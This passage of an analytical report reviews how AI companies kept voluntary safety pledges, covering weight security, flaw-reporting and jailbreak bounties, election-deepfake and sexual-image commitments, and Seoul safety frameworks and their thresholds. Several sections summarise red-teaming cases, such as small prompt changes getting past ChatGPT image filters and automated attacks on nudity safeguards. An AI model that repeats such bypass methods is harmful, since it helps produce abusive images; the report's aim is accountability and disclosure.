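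Other evidence supports some of the zeros. According to Transformer, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman found that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments explicitly mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a precursor. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence of self-replication tests at either company.

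### Why model weights scored so low

Wang and colleagues give two averages for the protection of model weights, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the table of results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir.

This commitment has three indicators: storing weights securely, detecting threats from insiders and limiting which staff have access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two of the three, Amazon and Google met one, and the paper's text lists the other eleven companies, including Palantir, at zero. The average is then 16.7%. But in the individual scores, Palantir gets all three points by default because the scorers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. This raises the average to 22.9% and, absurdly, makes Palantir the only company with a perfect score for guarding model weights.

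The lower figure better reflects what companies disclosed. Leaving Palantir out altogether gives almost the same result, 17.8%. The scorers also seem to have applied the default inconsistently, since Scale AI got no such points even though they assessed it on Donovan, a tool for planning military and intelligence operations.

Neither average shows how well companies protect their weights. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell security services of this kind, but they scored zero because they did not say clearly that they use them on their own models. A company that sells insider-threat detection probably protects its own most valuable files, so the zeros probably reflect a lack of disclosure. Google earned the point for limiting access but had published nothing about how it secured the weights of its Gemini models during training, though it very likely took some measures.

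That reasoning works less well for smaller companies. Stability AI has no security business, and the evidence does not indicate whether it protected its unreleased weights. Meta publishes the weights of its main models, which leaves less to steal after release, but the commitment still covered them before then. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the scorers found no evidence that it had started.

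Companies could probably disclose more without helping thieves. As Wang and colleagues point out, at least one company met each of the three indicators, and the points required only modest statements. Anthropic, for example, earned the insider-threat point because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider-threat programme, which tells a thief very little. Anthropic also keeps a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. The page makes Anthropic's claims much easier to check, though it doesn't prove that the company kept its commitments.

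### Trying out the reporting channels

The commitment on reporting flaws is easier for outsiders to test, because anyone can try to report one. In February 2024 Adam Jones, writing in a personal capacity, tested the 15 companies that had signed by then. Jones looked at how each company received reports, sent test reports to see whether the process worked, and scored the results out of 20. The trial covered ordinary security holes as well as flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks and bias. It also covered the British practices on the same subject.

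| Company | Jones's trial, February 2024 | Wang and colleagues' score for rewarding reports, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 20 | 50% |
| Nvidia | 20 | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 100% |
| Inflection | 16 | 50% |
| Meta | 14 | 50% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 100% |
| Cohere | 12 | 0% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 100% |
| Salesforce | 9 | 0% |
| Adobe | 6 | 50% |
| Amazon | 6 | 50% |
| IBM | 5 | 0% |
| Palantir | 5 | 0% |
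| Scale AI | 4 | 0% |
| Stability AI | 1 | 0% |

The average score was about 11 out of 20, which is poor because a company could have earned 17 points just by listing an email address and answering messages. Only Google, Nvidia and Microsoft did better than that. Jones found every company's press contact within minutes, so they all knew how to make themselves easy to reach. The companies handled ordinary security holes better than flaws in models, perhaps because they had been doing it longer.

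The two sets of scores agree only loosely. Nvidia had an exceptionally clear contact point for model flaws but no bounty that Wang and colleagues could find, so strictly speaking it had not met the commitment to offer rewards. But someone who has found a dangerous flaw may care more about a working contact address than a reward. Anthropic got full marks for bounties but only 13 in Jones's trial. One person's test reports are a small sample, and a slow reply might have been bad luck, but Jones saw how companies responded to reports, which a search of their websites could not show.

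Bounties can also exclude the flaws that matter most for safety. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models, while Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on the grounds that it covered them. This is more likely a disagreement about what counts as a model problem than the result of a change in OpenAI's rules, because Wang and colleagues cite a document from 2023, before Stein-Perlman's criticism. The White House text doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the only example it gives is "unsafe behaviors".

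A larger study suggests that the signatories were fairly typical of companies that provide models. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Companies that provide models did much better, with only 8% lacking a channel and 48% mentioning AI flaws or explicitly covering AI products.

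That 48% is close to the share of White House signatories that earned at least one point for bounties, eight out of 16. If the commitment had made a big difference, signatories should have been well ahead. The comparison is rough, because a policy can cover AI without offering a reward, and several signatories are probably among the model providers too. But it gives little reason to think the commitment changed much.

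Piao and colleagues also looked at which AI flaws companies accept reports about. Model extraction, where an attacker copies a model by questioning it repeatedly, was in scope 90% of the time. Prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, was in scope 71% of the time. Harmful outputs were in scope 45% of the time, jailbreaks 27%, and false statements that a model makes up 17%.

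Companies thus welcomed reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security holes, which threaten their own data and property, but were much less keen on reports of flaws that mainly endanger other people. They also had a practical reason to prefer the first kind, because an engineer can often close a security hole for good, whereas a model may produce harmful text in endless ways. Yet most of the real incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful content.

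By August 2026 this had only partly improved. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement that barred them from publishing without the company's consent. Someone who found such a jailbreak outside these programmes had no safe way to report it.

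Google and Meta still excluded jailbreaks. Google argued that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines and preferred people to use the reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, the buttons let them mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that had produced it. They also dispute Google's argument, because a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so the two have experience of the problem and an interest in more outside testing.

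Companies that never signed could be worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included evidence that xAI's model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply.

Anthropic has the most open channel. Anyone can report jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, without signing a secrecy agreement, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. Anthropic set up the channel after the US government reportedly had access to the model suspended, days after its launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why the rules for cyberattacks are so much more open than those for weapons. If they are right, the government's intervention achieved more here than the voluntary commitment had in three years.

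### Did commitment raise the scores?

Two patterns in the scores might suggest that the commitments worked. The July signatories outscored the September group, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Those six averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged about 40%.

These are largely the same finding, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average, so signing early didn't guarantee a high score, though Inflection is only one company. The extra time can't explain much, since the July group had less than two months more than the September group.

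Part of the Forum's lead comes from the scoring itself. Membership earned a company two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the gap shrinks from about 34 percentage points to about 30. The default points for marking content narrow the gap, because seven of the ten non-members got all four and only one member did. Leaving out only that commitment widens the gap to about 37 points. The difference is real, but membership did not necessarily cause it.

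The Forum may have helped a little. Companies that meet regularly can copy each other's methods, and none will want to be the one with nothing to report. The Forum's four founders averaged 78%, compared with 67% for Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024. That difference would fit with membership gradually improving a company's practices.

But Amazon and Meta were already behind the other four in October 2023, when the Cambridge reviewers scored the same six companies against the British list. The companies fell into the same two groups in both studies, even though the studies used different measures and were more than a year apart, which suggests that the scores mostly reflect lasting differences between companies. The White House text also suited the early signatories better, because it covered the most powerful general-purpose models, and the July version named several of their models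 as examples.

In Jones's trial, too, early signatories scored higher, with the July group averaging about 14 out of 20 and the September group about 8. But Forum members did not consistently outscore non-members. Inflection, a non-member, beat two of the Forum's founders, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nvidia, also a non-member, got full marks. Having a good process for receiving reports seems to have depended more on the company than on its memberships.

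Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports a similar ranking in a July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta came fourth. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which signed the White House commitments, failed. The institute also found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The early signatories were therefore still ahead of these rivals while retreating from some of their promises, which is hard to explain if the promises had put them ahead.

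Selection is therefore the better explanation for most of the gap, but the commitments probably had some effect. Inflection had no bug bounty before it started a closed pilot, which it described in a policy published in 2023. Google extended its bounty to attacks on generative AI the same year and titled the announcement "Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI". Google might have done this anyway, since it was putting generative AI into its products and already ran a large bounty scheme. Inflection's pilot is more likely to have resulted from the commitments, because the company had to build it from nothing.

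## Pledges against election deception and sexual images, 2024

Companies made two pledges in 2024, each on a single harm. One covered AI fakes that mislead voters, and the other covered sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Companies' later actions are easier to compare with these pledges than with the broad White House package of 2023, though both pledges left companies a lot of discretion.

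### The Munich accord

Technology companies announced the elections accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported 20 signatories that day, and the number later rose to 27. Twelve of the 27 make AI models: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection, LG AI Research, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. GitHub, LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok and X host users' posts. Gen, McAfee, Trend Micro, TrueMedia and Truepic offer security tools or tools for checking whether content is real. The other five are Arm, Intuit, NetApp, Nota and Zefr.

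The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers convincing AI-made images, sound and video that fake candidates or officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It doesn't cover text, such as a chatbot's answer giving the wrong polling date, and it excludes research models and models meant mainly for businesses. Anthropic signed even though, according to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, it offers no models that generate images, video or audio.

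The eight commitments ran only to the end of 2024, and their wording was cautious. Companies committed to "seeking to detect" fakes on their platforms and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels, but not to taking fakes down.

### How the Brennan Center gathered its evidence

A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The review relied on company statements made in replies to Senator Mark Warner's May 2024 letter to signatories, in progress updates on the accord's website that September, and in replies to emails the Center sent on 18 December.

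85% of companies answered the senator, about half sent an update for the website, and only 12 of the 27 replied to the Center. When companies reported, they addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

Failure to reply to the Center's emails is fairly weak evidence. The Center sent them a week before Christmas and set a deadline of "Monday, January 16th". That date was a Thursday, so Arm had to ask which day the Center meant. TrueMedia closed two days before the deadline.

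The replies also varied. ElevenLabs answered the same day with a link to an update from October. Google went through the 2023 White House commitments one by one, but for the elections accord it pointed to its September update. Amazon (2025) sent a general statement about responsible AI that does not mention elections, possibly because the Center had asked it about both sets of commitments in one email.

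Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains the scoring. Reviewers took the companies' claims as true and rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met or not reported. They then kept each company's best rating from the three rounds. The company ratings from the Brennan Center (2025) add up as follows, leaving out cases where a commitment did not apply:

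| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to label or identify AI content | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Assess models for election risks | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Detect fakes on platforms | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Respond to fakes | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Share methods across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tell the public what the company is doing | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Work with civil society and experts | 10 | 10 | 7 |
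| Educate the public | 10 | 4 | 13 |

Companies fully met 38% of the commitments that applied to them. Google and OpenAI met all eight. NetApp and Zefr reported nothing in any round, although Warner's office had never contacted Zefr.

### What companies could document

Companies found it easiest to document detection and response, because most large platforms already had moderators, rules against deception and buttons for reporting posts. Much of the labelling work also began before the accord. In 2019, for example, Adobe co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes labels showing where content comes from. Stability AI reported that it began blocking risky political prompts in its assistant after signing, but it might have done so without the accord.

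More companies reported nothing on public education than on any other commitment. Cost doesn't explain this well, since a company can publish a page about deepfakes for very little money. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, which have huge audiences, all met the commitment, while Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Inflection and Stability AI reported nothing. Relevance to the business therefore seems to have mattered more here than it did for the British list. Amazon is an exception, since it has a huge audience but also reported nothing.

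Model testing came next, with 11 of 21 companies reporting nothing about it. Microsoft was one of them, although Wang and colleagues found that it red-teams its models. Amazon got full marks for the email that never mentions elections. OpenAI had not addressed model testing in its letter to Warner or its website update, and got full marks after emailing a list of general safety tests. The ratings on this commitment may therefore reflect which companies wrote about testing more than which ones tested for election fakes. IBM also lost marks here, which may be unfair because it sells mainly to businesses and the accord excludes models meant for business use.

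Companies responded to the commitments on cooperation with general statements. Stability AI cited its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative without saying what it had contributed. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but named no specific detection method.

Only six companies fully met the commitment to tell the public what they were doing. This makes the rest of the table less reliable, because the Brennan Center had only company statements to work from.

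The Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election in 2024. It's hard to credit the accord for this unless we know how many fakes people would have made without it.

After the accord expired, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to commit to it for future elections and to publish regular transparency reports. By then some signatories had their own plans for the 2026 US midterms. Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI banned deceptive election uses and that Google's Gemini could recognise Google's watermark in uploaded files. These practices continued after the accord expired, which suggests that they did not depend much on it.

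### Who signed the pledge on sexual images

On 12 September 2024 the White House (2024) announced three commitments against image-based sexual abuse:

- Source training data responsibly and safeguard it from sexual abuse images: Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- Stress-test models repeatedly, and use feedback, to stop them producing such images: Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI.
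- Remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model": Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The White House text includes Cohere in the last commitment, although Neowin's *White House secures AI firms' pledges to combat image-based sexual abuse* left it out. Common Crawl was therefore the only signatory that did not make every commitment.

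Common Crawl collects web pages into an archive that developers use as training data, according to The Star's *Tech companies commit to fighting harmful AI sexual imagery* (2024). It offers no model to stress-test, which fully explains why it didn't commit to stress-testing. Its business explains less well why it didn't commit to removing nude images from training data, because a supplier of that data could do a lot about them. But the commitment made removal depend on the model's purpose, and Common Crawl can't know the purpose of every model trained on its archive.

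The pledge was fairly easy for Anthropic and Cohere to sign. Removing nudity from training data can make an image generator worse, but neither company had one. Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI did, so they had more to lose.

Engadget's *White House gets voluntary commitments from AI companies to curb deepfake porn* noted that Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta were missing from the commitments. The White House listed separate steps by Google and Meta, such as changes to Google's search engine and Meta's removal of about 63,000 Instagram accounts for attempted sexual extortion scams. Those steps concern how people find and share images. Google and Meta also make image generators, but neither joined the commitments on training data and stress-testing. Nor did Stability AI or xAI, whose models featured heavily in later events.

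### Evidence from open models

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) studied ten popular families of open-weight video models, whose weights anyone can download. It counted search results for each family on Reddit and on Civitai, a site where people share modified models. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for about 62% of the sexual models found on Civitai and an archive of it, but 41% of the other models. Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion was also disproportionately popular for sexual content on Reddit.

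No signatory of the White House pledge developed any of the ten. This doesn't show that the pledge worked, because the study looked only at open models and the signatories' best-known image generators are closed. The counts also cover sexual content in general, which Kamachee and colleagues used as a proxy for nonconsensual sexual images.

The same study offers the best evidence on whether removing nude images from training data helps. Stability AI trained the first version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on loosely filtered web data in 2022. It filtered out adult content for version 2 later that year. Users complained, and the company appears to have gone back to training on sexual content for its 2023 model, SDXL.

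| Model | Sexual variants on Civitai | Sexual variants per non-sexual variant |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The drop to 186 is partly because people made far fewer variants of version 2 for any purpose. The ratio is a fairer measure, and it still fell by more than half. Filtering therefore probably works but drives some users away, which would make this the most burdensome of the three commitments for a company with an image generator.

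A promise to filter training data can also achieve very little. Alibaba reported in a single sentence, without details, that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, but Wan still became the favourite model for sexual video. In April 2022, more than two years before the pledge, OpenAI reported that it had filtered sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data, so for OpenAI at least, the commitment partly described an existing practice.

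### Evidence from chatbots

The worst episode involved xAI, which had not signed. In late December 2025, people began using its Grok model to undress women and girls in photos. Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to Kamachee and colleagues, and posted images publicly on X. After authorities threatened penalties, xAI said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

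Signatories had similar problems, apparently on a smaller scale. JCNET's *Além de Grok, ChatGPT também tira roupa de pessoas sem permissão* (2026) describes a Brazilian reporter's test in which ChatGPT replaced clothes with swimwear in self-portraits and images of AI-made characters. OpenAI said it had recently loosened overly restrictive rules that had blocked images of adults in swimwear even in non-sexual settings. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a WIRED investigation which found that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to put women in bikinis. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily count ChatGPT's images because it doesn't post them on a public feed.

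The White House text doesn't define which images count as abuse, so it is debatable whether a bikini picture breaks the pledge. A researcher at InternetLab, a Brazilian think tank, told JCNET that such pictures can count as intimate images under Brazilian law even without full nudity.

The commitment to use feedback looks weaker still. In May 2026 the security company Mindgard told OpenAI that an innocent-looking prompt made ChatGPT produce gruesome and sexualised images. Mindgard got an automated reply, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. Mindgard thinks OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but small changes to the prompt got around this. OpenAI added more protections after the BBC asked about the images, but Mindgard said further small changes still worked.

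Newer models have not always been safer. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* reports that researchers at the security company White Circle used an automated method to attack the nudity safeguards of several image generators. Their success rate against OpenAI's models rose from 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 to 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. Against Google's, it rose from 9.5% for Nano Banana 2 to 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1. Both rates more than doubled, and repeated stress-testing should catch that kind of decline in safety before release. OpenAI, which signed the pledge on sexual images, did better than Google, which did not, but two companies are too few to credit the pledge for the difference.

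Plain requests are less successful than these determined attacks. In Guardian tests from October 2026, several chatbots refused some requests to remove women's dresses from simulated portraits but removed their hijabs, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). The tests covered bots from OpenAI, Google and xAI, so the gap was not limited to companies outside the pledge.

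### Did narrower wording help?

Wang and colleagues, who recommend precise commitments, credit the pledge on sexual images with following some of their advice. The pledge did fit companies' roles better than the 2023 package, but it is specific mainly about its subject. Each company still decides when removing nude images is appropriate and how much stress-testing is enough.

A rough comparison of the Munich ratings shows no sign that firmer wording greatly improves follow-through. The Brennan Center cites the commitments on technology and industry sharing as examples of binding language, and companies fully met those in 39% of the cases where they applied. Four other commitments only suggest actions, with phrases like "might include" or "for instance", and companies fully met those in 40% of cases. The Center judged the binding language more strictly, which could hide a small benefit.

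A narrow subject made failure easier to see, at least for sexual images. A reporter can ask a chatbot to undress a photo and see the result without the company's help. Outsiders can't inspect training data that way. When Kamachee and colleagues asked the developers of the ten video models about their safeguards, they got one brief reply, which said the company had filtered its data but not how. The Brennan Center proposed that signatories of future election accords pay into a common fund for independent audits. A similar arrangement for image models could let auditors check whether companies had removed the nude images from their training data.

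## The Seoul commitments and their Chinese counterpart

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Unlike the pledges on elections and sexual images, which dealt with harms that were already happening, these commitments are mostly about disasters that haven't happened yet, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed similar commitments in China, but these didn't require them to publish a framework.

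### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments together. The text sets out three outcomes:

1. Companies manage the risks of their most capable models. They assess those risks, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they will stay below them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses one. In the extreme, they will not develop or release the model.
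2. Companies are accountable for doing this. They assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources.
3. Outsiders can see what companies are doing. Companies publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and explain what part, if any, governments, academics and others play in judging the risks and checking compliance.

A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a framework requires a protective step. Companies have to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable risks. According to a footnote, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, a standard that proved demanding.

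The signatories also reaffirmed eight practices, including red-teaming and marking AI-generated content, that match the 2023 White House commitments almost item by item. Nine of the 16 signatories had already made those commitments to the White House, so the framework was the main addition for them.

The commitments define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Some signatories, such as Samsung, have arguably never made such a model. They could argue that they have nothing to write a framework about, although they promised to publish one.

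Four more companies joined later: the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. The UK government added their names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. MLex (2025) reported the addition of Nvidia and Magic that day.

### Who published a framework

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, tracks which signatories have published a framework. According to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the 20 had done so by December 2025 and six had not. Neither group includes IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, or Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

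The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, provides more recent evidence on seven of the signatories. It covers nine developers in total and uses evidence up to 3 June.

| Signatories | Safety framework | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Published and since updated | June 2026 |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | Published | December 2025 |
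| IBM, Samsung | Published a document of another kind | December 2025 |
| Mistral, Zhipu | No full framework published | June 2026 |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Technology Innovation Institute | None published | December 2025 |

Sources have disagreed about whether Zhipu (now Z.ai) has published a framework. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed one as published, with implementation in progress. METR listed none the following month, and by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute agreed with METR. The November entry was probably a mistake, or it may have counted a document that METR would not call a framework.

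The Seoul commitments probably changed what companies did more than the White House package had. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, but the seven other original signatories with frameworks published theirs afterwards, several of them close to the deadline. These companies may have expected laws to require frameworks eventually. But California's law and the EU's code of practice came months after the Paris summit, so neither explains the timing very well.

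Some companies were late or submitted unfinished work. An earlier version of METR's list included only a draft for xAI and nothing for Nvidia. xAI published its final version in August 2025, six months after the deadline.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signatories soon after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. METR also counted six original signatories without a framework, so most of the Fs probably went to them. Ten of the 16 had not publicly met every part of the commitment, including Meta and xAI, though both had published something. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company that had set them. These grades are one group's opinion, and its announcement includes no replies from the companies.

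### What the frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks by looking for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Some form of accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
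| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| When or how often to test | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

A company can include any of the three elements that all twelve frameworks share by writing a general paragraph. Thresholds were the core of the Seoul promise, but three of the twelve frameworks have none, so only nine of the 20 signatories had published a framework with thresholds by the end of 2025.

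The rarest element is a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities during testing. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly or didn't give it the right tools, and a more patient criminal might get much better results. A company that doesn't make this effort can therefore sincerely but wrongly conclude that its model is below the threshold.

The frameworks mostly cover the same dangers. Eleven cover the risk that models help people with biological or chemical weapons, and nearly all cover cyberattacks. Six also cover models that speed up AI research, which worries many researchers because AI abilities might then grow faster than safeguards.

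Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, is the exception. Its framework concentrates on risks such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination. It leaves out others, such as self-replicating AI, because Cohere says research on their likelihood is still immature. That reason is debatable, but most companies give no reason for leaving a danger out.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve documents more strictly. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, measuring them against limits, reducing them, and governance. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the other three groups. Two more then checked the scores for consistency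 across companies.

Each criterion was scored from 0% to 100%, and a promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. The median score was 18%.

The table shows these scores, the number of METR's elements in each framework, and the Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks. A panel of seven experts assigned the grades, taking later versions of the frameworks into account.

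| Company | METR's elements, out of 9 | Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | Not graded |
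| Naver | 5 | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | Not graded |

Six frameworks contain all nine elements, but their scores range from 18% to 34%, so the presence of an element is evidently a poor guide to its quality. For example, METR credits xAI with an element on protecting model weights, but Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 0% for its security measures because its framework described the standards in place only as "appropriate". Similarly, nine frameworks address when to test, but only five scored above 10% for committing to a regular schedule. Naver scored near the bottom overall but has one of the clearest schedules, with tests every three months or whenever a model's performance grows sixfold.

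The scores are very low partly because the standard is high. The criteria draw on practices that airlines and nuclear plants developed over decades, often after accidents, and Stelling and colleagues describe the criteria as an aspiration. It is fairer to compare each company's framework with what other AI companies have already written. A framework that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

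The ranking also deserves some caution. The study came from researchers at SaferAI, which had helped third-placed G42 write its framework. G42 makes some unusually firm promises, and the study publishes its reasons for every score, so this connection doesn't mean the scores are biased. But a company that has worked with its examiners probably knows better what they are looking for. Small gaps, like the one point between Meta and Google DeepMind, mean little.

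The documents also change quickly. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025. METR's *Published company policies* already lists version 3.4.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to set thresholds that someone could check. Most frameworks word them so that the company must judge whether a model has crossed them. Microsoft treats a model as high-risk if it gives "meaningful uplift" to a moderately skilled person trying to make a known weapon. Anthropic's version 2.2 set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical education to make one. Two careful testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

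OpenAI was a little more precise. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools of 2021, which at least fixes a baseline. A model crosses OpenAI's top threshold for AI self-improvement if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

Such numbers are rare. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for measurable risk thresholds. None scored above 10% for measurable targets on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. No company said what probability of a catastrophe it would accept, even when it defined the catastrophe. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

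Some of this vagueness is excusable, because nobody knows exactly how a laboratory test score translates into the danger of an attack, and a precise number might be wrong. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and did not tie them to any limit on acceptable risk. But vague thresholds also suit a company that wants to release its next model on schedule, and an outsider cannot tell whether a company chose them for that reason or because of scientific uncertainty.

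A precise threshold can also be awkward for a developer whose model exceeds it. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the one for cyberattacks. xAI published its final framework a month later without those thresholds. It had also promised to share test results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

### Who decides, and who checks

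Most frameworks describe how the company decides whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They are much weaker on who could overrule that decision.

Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for this kind of risk in any detail, and only G42 had set up a formal management committee for it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decisions. At Naver, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. At most other companies, the chief executive keeps a lot of discretion.

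Outside review is also patchy. G42 promised an annual external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so it could pass even if those procedures were inadequate. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security for the more dangerous models. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

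Governance is the area where companies could improve most easily. Combining the best existing passages would give a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%, and that gap is wider than in any other area. Measuring how dangerous a model is remains an unsolved scientific problem, but a company can appoint a risk officer for the cost of one salary. That officer could then refuse to approve managers' plans. This suggests that companies avoid some measures mainly because they would limit what managers can do later.

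Amazon scored highest on security, at 74%, and had also done well on protecting its data centres in the British scores of 2023. It gave nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Meta scored 10%. Its framework promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable", which could excuse almost any shortfall.

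The newer versions have not fixed these problems. Five American developers published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. The Future of Life Institute still found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

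A framework that requires little is also easier to implement. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported, based on survey answers, that Anthropic and xAI had both implemented most of their safeguards. Yet xAI's framework had scored 5% for reducing risks, the lowest of the twelve frameworks, while Anthropic's had scored 41%. By July 2026 the institute judged that xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

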